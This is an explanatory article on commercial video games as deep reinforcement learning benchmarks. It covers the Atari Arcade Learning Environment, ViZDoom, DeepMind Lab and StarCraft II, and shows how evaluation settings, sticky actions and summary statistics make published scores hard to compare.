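# Commercial video games as benchmarks for deep reinforcement learning, and why their results are hard to compare with Atari

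## Why researchers looked beyond Atari

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning combines it with a deep neural network, a large adjustable function that can turn raw input such as screen pixels into decisions. Researchers often test their methods on video games, which run quickly and have a built-in score. In the first half of the 2010s, the standard test became a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. From 2016, several groups proposed newer commercial games as harder successors, starting with the shooter Doom, followed by Minecraft, StarCraft II and Dota 2.

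### Agents, observations and rewards

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, fires torpedoes at enemies, picks up swimmers and must surface before the air runs out. The program playing the game is the *agent*, and the game is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, in this case the picture on the screen, and picks an *action*, one of 18 combinations of joystick position and button. The environment then returns the next picture and a *reward*, a number that on Atari is usually the change in score since the last step. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, based on what the agent has observed so far. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward over a whole game, or *episode*.

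Much of the difficulty comes from the delay between actions and their effects. A torpedo that hits scores almost at once, but a submarine that stays down too long is penalized only when its air runs out. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) pointed out that thousands of steps may pass before an action visibly affects the score. The agent then has to work out which of those steps were responsible.

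An environment is *fully observable* when the current observation contains everything that matters for the agent's next choice, as the board does in checkers, and *partially observable* when it doesn't. In principle, an agent can compensate for the missing information by remembering everything it has seen and done and using that history to work out how probable each hidden situation is. These probabilities, called the *belief state*, are all the best policy needs, but Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the calculation as hopelessly intractable.

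A single Atari screen is partially observable in this sense, since a still picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Atari agents get round this with *frame stacking*, in which they receive the last four screens as one observation and can read the ball's direction from the differences. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, could not identify any Atari game in their comparison that was still partially observable given four frames, so they had to test memory with a modified version of Pong in which the picture flickers. An Atari agent can therefore do without a long memory. In a first-person game, however, four frames do not reveal an enemy who has been standing behind a wall for a minute.

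A second device, *frame skipping*, controls how often the agent chooses an action. A *frame* is one screen update, and a *decision step* is one choice by the agent. Mnih and colleagues let their agent choose on every fourth frame and repeated its last action in between. Running the emulator takes far less computation than running the network, so the agent could play roughly four times as many games in the same time. The one exception was Space Invaders, where the agent chose on every third frame because the blinking lasers happened to be invisible on every fourth.

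### Discount factor and effective horizon

An agent that weighs rewards over time needs an exchange rate between now and later. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step by which it is delayed. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, its *return*:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts for about 37% of a point now, and a point 500 steps away for less than 1%. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), and researchers use that sum as a rule of thumb for the *effective horizon*, the number of steps ahead that the agent takes into account:

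effective horizon ≈ 1/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99 this gives 100 steps. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, also describe γ as the probability that the game continues for one more step. If the risk of the game ending is constant, an agent lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is the same figure. They add that in richer environments this risk may not be known or constant.

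If each decision step lasts T seconds, the horizon in game time is H = T/(1 − γ), as given in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An Atari agent that chooses on every fourth frame, at 60 frames a second, makes 15 decisions a second, so γ = 0.99 gives it a horizon of a little under seven seconds. If it chose on every frame, the same γ would give a horizon of less than two seconds. Engineers who want a fixed time horizon can set γ = 1 − T/H, as in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of combustion engines.

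Researchers choose the discount factor γ, and their choice affects the score. A value very close to 1 best matches the undiscounted total that people care about, but the longer horizon makes learning harder because more actions could be responsible for each reward. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) found that the usual value of 0.99 gave the best result in most Atari games, but in Seaquest an agent with γ = 0.9, a horizon of only ten steps, scored 15% higher. With 0.99, the network paid attention to the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen, which matters in the long run, at the expense of more urgent things.

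### The Arcade Learning Environment and the Deep Q-Network

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the ALE, software that gives researchers a common interface to dozens of Atari games through an emulator of the console. It gives the agent a 160-by-210-pixel screen, accepts one of the 18 joystick actions and returns the change in score. It runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's speed. It can also save and restore a game at any point, which lets a planning program try out possible futures.

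Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test general competence, and set three conditions for a fair test: the tasks should be varied, each should be interesting enough to resemble something an agent might face in practice, and an independent party should have created them, to avoid experimenter bias. They tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on fifty others. One method that did reasonably well on the five did much worse on the rest. Learning agents beat simple baselines, such as playing randomly or repeating one action throughout, in 40 of 55 games. Platform games such as Montezuma's Revenge seemed to need planning far beyond what these agents could do.

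Mnih and colleagues, at DeepMind, then brought deep learning to the ALE with the Deep Q-Network, or DQN. The network estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. A correct estimate has to agree with itself from one step to the next:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′) ]

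Here r is the reward and s′ is the situation that follows. Training compares the two sides of the equation for a remembered move and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. The agent picks the action with the largest Q, but during training it makes some moves at random to discover alternatives. At first all its moves are random, and later one in ten is.

Networks trained this way had a reputation for instability, partly because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the agent's current behavior determines what it sees next. DQN eased both problems with *experience replay*, which stores up to a million recent frames and trains the network on random samples of them.

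The 2013 version of DQN trained for 10 million frames on each of seven games, using the same network architecture and settings. It scored 168 on Breakout against 31 for an expert human player, and also beat the human on Pong and Enduro. On Seaquest it scored 1,705 against the human's 28,010, and on Q\*bert 1,952 against 18,900. Mnih and colleagues attributed these low scores to the games' need for a strategy over long stretches of time.

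Two years later DeepMind published a larger study in *Nature*. According to Kumaran and Hassabis's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games and scored above 75% of a professional games tester's level in more than half of the games. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back. Plaat (2020) writes in the textbook *Learning to Play* that games researchers had widely thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and he counts the Atari result as one of the shocks that changed their minds. Because DQN already played many of the games well, Atari also became less of a challenge for researchers.

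### The case for commercial games

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) make the fullest case for games in *StarCraft II*, a joint paper by DeepMind and the game's developer, Blizzard. Outsiders designed these games to be difficult and interesting for people, so researchers cannot quietly adjust the task to suit the algorithm. A score or a win gives a clear measure of success. Every laboratory can run the same software with the same rules, and some games have many keen players to test an agent against. Vinyals and colleagues also mention that games produce a rich stream of images and that simulations can run many times under precise control.

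These advantages all apply to Atari games, which are also commercial products, so they explain why researchers use games but not why they would want games other than Atari's. Even a clear score may reward the wrong thing. In Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best baseline was an agent that in effect refused to play and so never lost a point.

In *ViZDoom*, Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) at Poznan University of Technology argued for moving beyond Atari because its games are two-dimensional, their worlds hardly resemble the real one, and the player has a third-person view, whereas a mobile robot has a first-person view. They added that the best deep reinforcement learning algorithms already outperformed human players on average, so the field needed something harder. The first three points concern realism and the last concerns difficulty. These concerns are independent,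 since a game could be realistic and easy, or as abstract as Go and very hard.

As an alternative to Atari, ViZDoom's developers built software that lets an agent play the 1993 shooter Doom from the picture on the screen. They concede that Doom is only partly three-dimensional, but they chose it after comparing seven game engines, largely for practical reasons. Doom is open source, takes up 40 megabytes, and can draw nearly 7,000 small frames a second on one processor core, compared with 35 a second in normal play. ViZDoom can also wait for the agent to choose an action, and users can build their own maps, rewards and rules.

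Kempka and colleagues tested a learning method close to DQN on two tasks. In the first, the agent stood in a rectangular room opposite a motionless monster and could step left, step right or shoot. They trained separate agents that skipped between 0 and 40 frames after each decision. The average score was 51.5 points with no skipped frames, 82.2 with four, and 56.2 with forty, which made the agent's movements too coarse to aim well. Skipping four to ten frames gave the best balance of learning speed and final score.

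The researchers described that task as closer to a flat arcade game, so their second task was a maze with an acid floor, where the agent had to collect medical kits and avoid poison to stay alive. After 29 hours of training and testing, it averaged about 1,300 points out of a possible 2,100, compared with 284 for standing still. It often stayed in place, turning left and right, and from some starting positions it did no better than random play.

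Full matches against opponents were harder. In *ViZDoom Competitions*, Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018) described two public contests, in 2016 and 2017, in which bots fought one another using only the screen as input. The learned bots were capable but could not yet compete with people.

### From Doom to StarCraft II

Other platforms soon followed. In July 2016, Microsoft publicly released Project Malmo, a platform for testing agents in Minecraft that it had been sharing with a small group of computer scientists (Linn, 2016, *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research*). Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016) chose Minecraft for its complex three-dimensional worlds and endless variety of play, as they explain in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*. That December, DeepMind released a platform it already used internally, described in *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo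 and colleagues, 2016). Vinyals and colleagues released SC2LE, the StarCraft II Learning Environment, in 2017.

| Date | Platform | Game or engine | Makers | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | ALE | Atari 2600 games | Bellemare and colleagues, University of Alberta | Dozens of varied games through one interface |
| May 2016 | ViZDoom | Doom | Kempka and colleagues, Poznan | First-person view, fast, custom scenarios |
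| July 2016 | Project Malmo (public release) | Minecraft | Microsoft | Open-ended three-dimensional worlds |
| December 2016 | DeepMind Lab | Quake III Arena engine | DeepMind | Richer visuals and physics; mazes, memory tasks, laser tag |
| 2017 | SC2LE | StarCraft II | DeepMind and Blizzard | Long matches between opponents on a partly hidden map |

Choosing an engine was a matter of judgement. Kempka and colleagues regretfully rejected Quake III Arena, mainly because it lacked scripting. Seven months later, DeepMind built DeepMind Lab on the same engine and added its own scripting layer. Beattie and colleagues claimed that its physics were more natural than ViZDoom's. *Unity* (2018), which introduced a rival platform, described DeepMind Lab's physics and graphics as the product of decades-old technology, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) lists DeepMind Lab as no longer actively maintained.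 A commercial engine saves researchers from building a world from scratch, but it becomes outdated and needs maintenance.

### Difficulty and measurement

A benchmark has to separate better methods from worse ones, and a game cannot do this if every method fails at it. In SC2LE, Vinyals and colleagues trained standard agents on the full game of StarCraft II, and none made significant progress. They therefore also supplied seven mini-games, small maps that each exercise a few skills, on which the agents reached roughly the level of a novice. The mini-games produce usable scores, but they lack the independence that was the first argument for using a commercial game, because the researchers designed them and their reward rules. ViZDoom goes further in this direction by letting users build their own scenarios, and Kempka and colleagues present the ability to match a scenario's difficulty to the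 algorithm under test as a strength.

The Atari collection needed such a compromise less because its games already ranged from easy to nearly impossible. Bellemare and colleagues defended the console's weak hardware, arguing that it kept games challenging while leaving progress within reach. A single large game has no such range unless someone adds it, for instance with computer opponents of increasing strength.

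It is also hard to tell why an agent fails in a complex game. Beattie and colleagues list vision, fine motor control, navigation, planning and exploration among the demands of DeepMind Lab, and call each a research question in its own right. When an agent fails at a task that combines them, the result gives little indication of which one caused the failure. Better scores can also be misleading. In the ViZDoom shooting task, changing only the number of skipped frames raised the average score from 51.5 to 82.2, with the same algorithm, network and room. If two laboratories had reported those scores for different algorithms, they might well have credited the gap to the better algorithm.

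## Atari: how scores are produced and why they often do not match

Published Atari scores often differ because of the settings used, not the algorithm. Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combines six improvements to DQN, has a median score of 223 in one collection of published results, on a scale where a human tester scores 100. In a later paper that reports new runs of Rainbow, the median is 147. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023) compared the two figures in *Atari-5* and suspected that the laboratories had used different game settings.

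The ALE leaves many such settings to the user. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) surveyed how researchers used it and found that they often compared scores produced under different rules. One reason is that rerunning older methods takes a lot of computing time. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019), training one agent on one game took about a week on one graphics processor, or more than a year for all 61 games.

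### Lives, buttons and time limits

Most Atari games give the player several lives. The ALE's developers ended an episode when the game was over. For its 2015 study in *Nature*, DeepMind ended each training episode when the agent lost a life, but still tested the agent on whole games. Under this rule, losing a life cuts off all future reward, which gives the agent a strong signal to avoid dying. Toromanoff and colleagues consider this unfair to agents that have to learn the value of a life without that signal. Machado and colleagues mention a study in which ending episodes at each lost life lowered the score, and they recommend ending them only when the game is over.

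Researchers have not settled on one rule for when an episode ends. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) compares the software libraries that most of them use to connect an agent to the ALE. By default, Dopamine and Gymnasium end an episode at game over, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it when the agent loses a life. Castro trained DQN both ways, with five runs each, and found that the choice can have a large effect on the score. Researchers who use different libraries with default settings can therefore be training their agents on different tasks.

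The number of available actions also varies. Many games treat some of the 18 combinations of joystick and button as identical. In Phoenix, pushing the stick diagonally to the left has the same effect as pushing it straight left, so the ALE can offer the agent a reduced set of eight actions. Most libraries use the reduced set by default, which spares the agent from learning which actions are duplicates. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer the full set because it does not build in that game-specific knowledge, and because the reduced set for some games differs between versions of the Atari library. This difference caused problems for one attempt to reproduce DeepMind's Breakout score.

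The full set of 18 actions can slow learning, however. In Breakout and many other games, the player has to press the fire button to start, and in some games has to press it again after each lost life. An agent may take a long time to find the right action, and meanwhile it fills its replay memory with useless frames.

The time limit on an episode affects scores even more directly. Researchers need a limit because a few games might otherwise never end. Machado and colleagues stopped play after five minutes, while most later papers allowed 30 minutes (108,000 frames), the ALE's default. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows with the time available and is about six times as high under the longer limit.

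A time limit can also hide real differences between agents. Rainbow and two other strong agents have almost the same scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them survive until the 30 minutes are up. In other games, the limit changes the best way to play. Aitchison and colleagues point out that in Demon Attack, a shooting game, a short limit rewards taking risks to score quickly, while a long one rewards staying alive. Papers also do not always apply the limit they appear to use. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed that the highest published score for Atlantis, 2,311,815, seemed impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

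The Standardized Atari Benchmark for General Reinforcement Learning (SABER) is a proposed standard with, in practice, no time limit. An episode may last up to 100 hours but ends if the agent goes five minutes without any reward. The five-minute rule was added after bugs were found in the emulator. Battle Zone regularly got stuck, and in one case more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. In Asterix, the score counter rolls over at one million, and the ALE passes this on to the agent as a reward of minus one million. Agents that played almost perfectly therefore ended up with arbitrary scores between zero and one million, and a weaker agent could score higher than a stronger one.

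### How long an agent trains, and which score counts

DeepMind trained DQN for 200 million frames in 2015, and this became the usual budget. At 60 frames a second, that is about 38 days of continuous play. (Castro's introduction misprints this as 38 hours.) Other budgets have been far smaller or far larger. The Atari 100k benchmark, which tests how quickly agents learn, allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. At four frames per decision, that is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. DeepMind's Agent57, published in 2020, trained for 90 billion frames, or about 47 years of play.

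When agents train on such different numbers of frames, their scores reflect both the quality of the algorithm and the amount of experience it received. In the results that Aitchison and colleagues collected, Agent57 has a median of 1,975 and Rainbow 227, but Agent57 had 450 times as many frames. To give a better idea of the effect of experience alone, Toromanoff and colleagues trained the same agent, an improved Rainbow, once with a single copy playing and once with ten copies playing at the same time and sharing their experience. The ten copies played about 1.2 billion frames instead of 200 million, while the network received the same number of training updates. The average score rose from 28,015 to 274,491 in Asterix and from 7,385 to 24,183 in Space Invaders.

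Setting the training budget in episodes creates a different problem, because in many games a better player survives longer. The ALE's developers trained each agent for a fixed number of episodes, so in these games an agent that learned quickly received more training data, which could widen its lead. Setting the budget in frames avoids this, provided that researchers state whether they count skipped frames.

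Large budgets also limit who can check the results. Aitchison and colleagues estimated that reproducing a single run of Rainbow on 57 games would cost between $10,670 and $35,759 in rented computing, and a run of Agent57 between $30,673 and $110,352. Of the 17 algorithms with full results on a public leaderboard, only one came from a research group outside Google and DeepMind.

After training, researchers must choose which score to report. In its 2015 study, DeepMind tested DQN at regular intervals and reported the score of the best version, a method many others copied. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck, and it hides how the agent performed afterwards. Machado and colleagues give an example from the game Centipede. One of their agents, a simpler learner with hand-designed features, reached a high score early in training and then lost the ability to play well. DQN's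 best score was much lower, so a table of best scores would rank it below the simpler agent, even though DQN kept its skill better.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the choice of scoring method apparently reversed a published ranking. An agent called CURL appeared to beat an older agent, DER, but CURL's developers had used a method similar to reporting the best score. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published figures, and they concluded that DER was the better agent.

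Machado and colleagues recommend reporting an agent's average score over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. Researchers who train for fewer frames can then compare their results with the earlier figures. The average also reflects how the agent plays while it is still learning and exploring.

### The Brute and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and in almost all games the emulator is *deterministic*, meaning that the same sequence of actions from the start always produces the same game. An agent can therefore score well by finding one good sequence and repeating it without looking at the game. This is called an *open-loop policy*, and it would be useless in most real tasks, where no situation repeats exactly.

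To demonstrate the problem, some researchers in Machado's group wrote an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and records the reward that followed each action. Since the game never varies, one visit to a branch is enough to establish its value. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the highest total reward, replays the best sequence so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. It never has to recognise a ship or an enemy on the screen. In an earlier test under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

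Machado and colleagues then introduced *sticky actions*. On each frame, with a probability of 0.25, the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one:

executed action = new action (probability 0.75) or previous action (probability 0.25)

A new action has a 75% chance of taking effect on each frame until it does, so the average delay is only a third of a frame. An agent that watches the screen can adjust to a late move. A memorised sequence is much more fragile. If it changes action only 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

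In the experiment, each agent played five games for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
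| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores barely changed. Machado and colleagues concluded that sticky actions expose memorisation without making the games harder for agents that react to the screen. This is mostly right, but the scores of the third agent, the learner with hand-designed features, fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders.

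Researchers had already tried other ways to add randomness. In DeepMind's 2015 study, the agent did nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each test game. The game is deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still work well. Another option is to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, but this can make even a careful agent fail. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong move near the edge loses a life. With sticky actions, the agent can let go of the joystick before it reaches the edge, and the old action will very probably have stopped by the time it gets there.

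Researchers disagree about whether agents should also train with sticky actions. Go-Explore, a 2019 algorithm, achieved record scores in the hard game Montezuma's Revenge by training without any randomness, and its developers argued for some benchmarks that require randomness in training and others that don't. Toromanoff and colleagues require the same conditions in training and testing, which they consider closer to realistic tasks. Open-loop play later turned up in a StarCraft benchmark as well.

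The table compares the rules behind Rainbow's original results with the two proposed standards and with the defaults that Castro listed in 2025.

| Setting | Rainbow as published in 2018 | Machado and colleagues | SABER | Defaults in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training episode ends | When a life is lost | At game over | At game over | Depends on the library |
| Actions | Reduced set | All 18 | All 18 | Reduced set |
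| Sticky actions | No | Yes, 0.25 | Yes, 0.25 | Yes, 0.25 |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 hours, or 5 minutes without reward | 30 minutes |
| Reported score | Best version | Last 100 training episodes | Last 100 training episodes | Up to the researcher |

### The human baseline

A thousand points may be excellent in one game and poor in another, so researchers rescale each score before they combine games. The usual *human-normalised score* is

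100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0% and the human scores 100%. If random play earns 200 points in some game and the human 5,200, an agent with 2,700 points is halfway between them and gets 50%. The human is normally the games tester who played for DeepMind's 2015 study. Calling an agent "superhuman" on Atari usually means that it beat this one person.

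Toromanoff and colleagues converted the world records for 58 of the games to the same scale. The median record was about 4,400%, so in half of the games the record holder was at least 44 times as far above random play as the tester. Rainbow's published median was about 200%, above the tester's level but far below the median record.

They proposed using the records as the 100% mark. On this scale, Rainbow's original results had a median of 4.20%. They then trained their own version of Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lost lives, and its median was 2.61%. Both versions had a 30-minute limit and 200 million training frames. The difference of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as the 1.8 points between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same rules. A laboratory could therefore gain nearly as much by choosing favourable settings as the field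 had gained from several years of better algorithms. The experiment does not show how much each setting contributed, and the researchers had the resources for only one run on most games.

They also measured the effect of the time limit on their version of Rainbow:

| Time limit | Median, % of record | Mean, % of record | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35 | 14.86 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61 | 17.09 | 1 |
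| None | 2.83 | 24.54 | 3 |

World records are also biased. A record is the best attempt by any player, often after several hours of play, while the agent's score is an average over 100 episodes. Comparing the two has the same problem as comparing one agent's best score with another's final score. The tester's score and the world record are better treated as two reference points, one fairly low and one extremely high. Most researchers have kept the tester as their baseline, which at least makes new results easier to compare with old ones.

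Agents score below the records partly because of how they train. DeepMind clipped every reward to −1, 0 or 1 so that it could use the same learning parameters for all games, and most libraries still do this by default. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row score 300 points, but the game awards them all at once, so the agent receives a reward of only 1. It therefore learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. The discount factor creates a similar mismatch, because agents learn to maximise discounted rewards but researchers report the undiscounted score. Castro recommends that papers state the discount factors used for training and for evaluation.

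### Combining many games into one number

Papers usually reduce dozens of normalised scores to a single figure, and the way they do it can decide which agent comes out ahead. The following example uses invented scores for two agents, with one run in each of eight games:

| | Human-normalised scores, % | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0, 0, 0, 60, 60, 80, 100, 2,100 | 300 | 60 | 50 |
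| Agent B | 20, 30, 50, 50, 50, 130, 130, 180 | 80 | 50 | 70 |

Agent A has a far higher mean because of one game, without which its mean would be 43. The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores when the number of scores is even. It is not distorted by the 2,100, but it also does not reflect that agent A learned nothing in three games. The *interquartile mean* discards the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. For agent A this leaves 0, 60, 60 and 80, with an average of 50. For agent B it leaves 50, 50, 50 and 130, with an average of 70, which puts agent B ahead.

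Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing scores with the interquartile mean, calculated over all runs in all games. They found that two well-known agents scored more than 5,000% on James Bond, which inflated their means. They also found that the ranking of several agents on the full Atari benchmark changed with the choice of summary statistic.

Training the same algorithm twice gives different results, because the network starts from random values and the agent explores at random. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on the Atari 100k benchmark, then checked what would have happened with fewer runs. Most published results came from three or five runs, but a reliable median took 50 to 100. Two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still produce medians 20% apart. The interquartile mean varied much less, so researchers could use it to detect a real improvement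 with far fewer runs.

The drawback of an interquartile mean is that it discards the lowest quarter of the scores, which in Atari often come from the games that are hardest to explore. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which an agent falls short of 100%, counting scores above 100% as 100%. In the example, the gap is 50 points for agent A and 37.5 for agent B.

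To reduce the computation needed for evaluation, Aitchison and colleagues used published scores from 62 algorithms to test every possible group of five games and find the one that best predicted the median score over all 57. They chose Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert, and called the set Atari-5. Its estimate is usually within about 10% of the full median. Some games, such as Pong, are nearly useless for this purpose because most algorithms easily reach the highest possible score.

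Aitchison and colleagues then tested Atari-5 on results from a paper they had not used to choose the games. It underestimated the medians of four algorithms by 13% to 26%, but kept them in the same order except for one swap. That paper also contained the unusually low Rainbow score of 147, so the larger error may come from different game settings. Atari-5 is thus reasonable for comparing algorithms under the same rules but a poor substitute for the full median. It also predicts scores on the hardest exploration games badly, and they advise testing those games separately. Other small selections are riskier, since the ranking of two algorithms can change with the choice of games.

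### Whether Atari is saturated

By 2023 an agent had passed the human baseline on Atari 100k with less than two hours of play per game. Many researchers consider the Atari benchmark saturated because improvements have become hard to find. Castro accepts that the ALE may no longer be useful to anyone who only wants agents that play Atari well, but argues that a benchmark should help researchers understand why a method works and whether it will work elsewhere. The ALE's age is an advantage for this purpose because researchers know its games well, and it still offers the variety and independence that Bellemare and colleagues asked of a fair test.

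The ALE is also easy to extend. Researchers have added difficulty levels, continuous joystick movements, multiplayer games and versions that hide part of the screen. Castro wants researchers to use it for experiments that change one thing at a time, and to study results game by game instead of claiming the highest average. His case for small, controlled experiments is persuasive, but he partly concedes the point about saturation, since he no longer expects the overall score to measure progress.

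Work from 2026 supports him and also suggests that Atari is saturated only for some games and budgets. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten games that the developers of Agent57 had singled out as especially difficult, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. These games give rewards rarely or long after the actions that earned them. In Private Eye, picking up a gun that the player needs takes about 600 correct decisions in a row, which an agent is very unlikely to make by moving randomly.

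Wayfarer deals with this by learning *options*, skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. One network learns which situations are far apart, based on how slowly the agent's experience changes between them. A second network learns skills for moving towards or away from those distant situations, without needing points from the game. A third network chooses between these skills and ordinary joystick moves to increase the score. In Private Eye, after 6% of training, the agent could reach the gun using one of these skills.

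Lintunen and Machado used sticky actions, all 18 actions, no information about lives and 200 million frames, with five runs per game. Taking the human tester as 100%, Wayfarer had a median of 69%, an interquartile mean of 65% and a mean of 54%. It did better than Rainbow and roughly as well as DreamerV3, an agent that also learns from imagined games. In Pitfall!, no agent in the comparison scored above zero. The hardest Atari games therefore still show differences between good methods under the standard rules and budget. Agent57's 2020 paper is subtitled *Outperforming the Atari human benchmark*, but Agent57 needed 90 billion frames to do so.

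The same study shows how much the apparent size of an improvement can depend on the summary statistic. Lintunen and Machado trained Wayfarer with and without its options for 100 million frames. The options improved the median by a factor of 2.51, the interquartile mean by 1.44 and the mean by 1.21.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Atari to study how much an algorithm's results differ between runs. They point out that the usual error bars show how precisely researchers know an algorithm's average, and that these shrink as the number of runs grows. Someone who can train an agent only once needs to know how far a single run may be from that average. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on the Atari-5 games and measured the range that covers the middle 90% of runs.

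On a scale from 0% for the lowest score to 100% for the highest, Rainbow's median over the whole of training was 57%, with a range of 49% to 63%, and DQN's was 23%, with a range of 11% to 28%. Even an unlucky run of Rainbow therefore tends to beat a lucky run of DQN, so Rainbow's advantage holds when both are tested under the same rules. However, Rainbow's scores vary between runs nearly as much as DQN's, so the newer algorithm is not much more predictable.

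The ALE normally waits until the agent has chosen its next action, however long that takes. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves a real Atari joystick while a camera films the game on a small screen. The game runs at 60 frames a second and does not wait for the agent. About 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, pass between an image appearing on the screen and the joystick reaching its new position, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action.

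The agent learned to play six games, including Pong, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, in about five and a half hours each. Javed and colleagues measured its average reward per step over its whole lifetime, so the results cannot be compared directly with the usual scores at 200 million frames. They then had the trained agents play with a second robot built to the same design, and the agents did worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept missing the ball by a small margin. In Pong and Kangaroo, the researchers let the agents continue learning on the second robot, and the agents' play improved again.

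## StarCraft II as a learning environment

StarCraft II is a science-fiction strategy game that Blizzard released in 2010, and most people play it online against other people. The StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE) came out in August 2017 with a set of mini-games and a collection of recorded human matches.

In the standard match, two players start in different places on a map. Their workers collect two resources, minerals and vespene gas. The players spend these on buildings, which produce fighting units and unlock better ones. A player wins by eliminating all of the opponent's buildings. Each player commands one of three *races*, Terran, Zerg or Protoss, which have different units and buildings. Both players act at the same time, and at the "fast" speed the simulation advances 22.4 *game steps*, or updates, a second. A match can last a few minutes or an hour.

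A player can face the built-in AI instead of another person. This AI follows scripted rules and has ten difficulty levels. The top three cheat by seeing more of the map or receiving extra resources. Vinyals and colleagues considered the scripts narrow and easy to exploit, but useful as a first opponent because they play far better than random and always at the same strength.

Randomness plays a small role in StarCraft II, mainly in weapon timing and the order in which the game updates its units. Researchers can largely remove it by fixing the random seed, but this brings back the repeatability that the Brute exploited on Atari.

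### Four sources of difficulty

Vinyals and colleagues gave four reasons why StarCraft II is harder for a learning agent than earlier benchmarks.

*Many units and players.* The agent competes with an opponent and also commands up to several hundred units, which have to work together.

StarCraft II hides information from the player. The camera shows only part of the map, so the player has to move it to see the rest, and the *fog of war* hides every area where the player has no units. To find out what the opponent is building, a player has to send a scout and remember what it saw. An agent can also lose sight of its own orders. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found memory critical because the observation shows where a marine is but not the path the agent chose for it. Without memory, the agent tends to choose the same path again when it could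 be doing something else.

*A very large number of actions.* In *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017) put the number at roughly 100 million on a screen of only 84 by 84 pixels. An Atari game has at most 18. Almost all of the 100 million come from a single command, which selects units by drawing a rectangle around them. It needs two corner points and a yes-or-no choice about whether to keep the units already selected:

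2 × 84² × 84² ≈ 99.6 million

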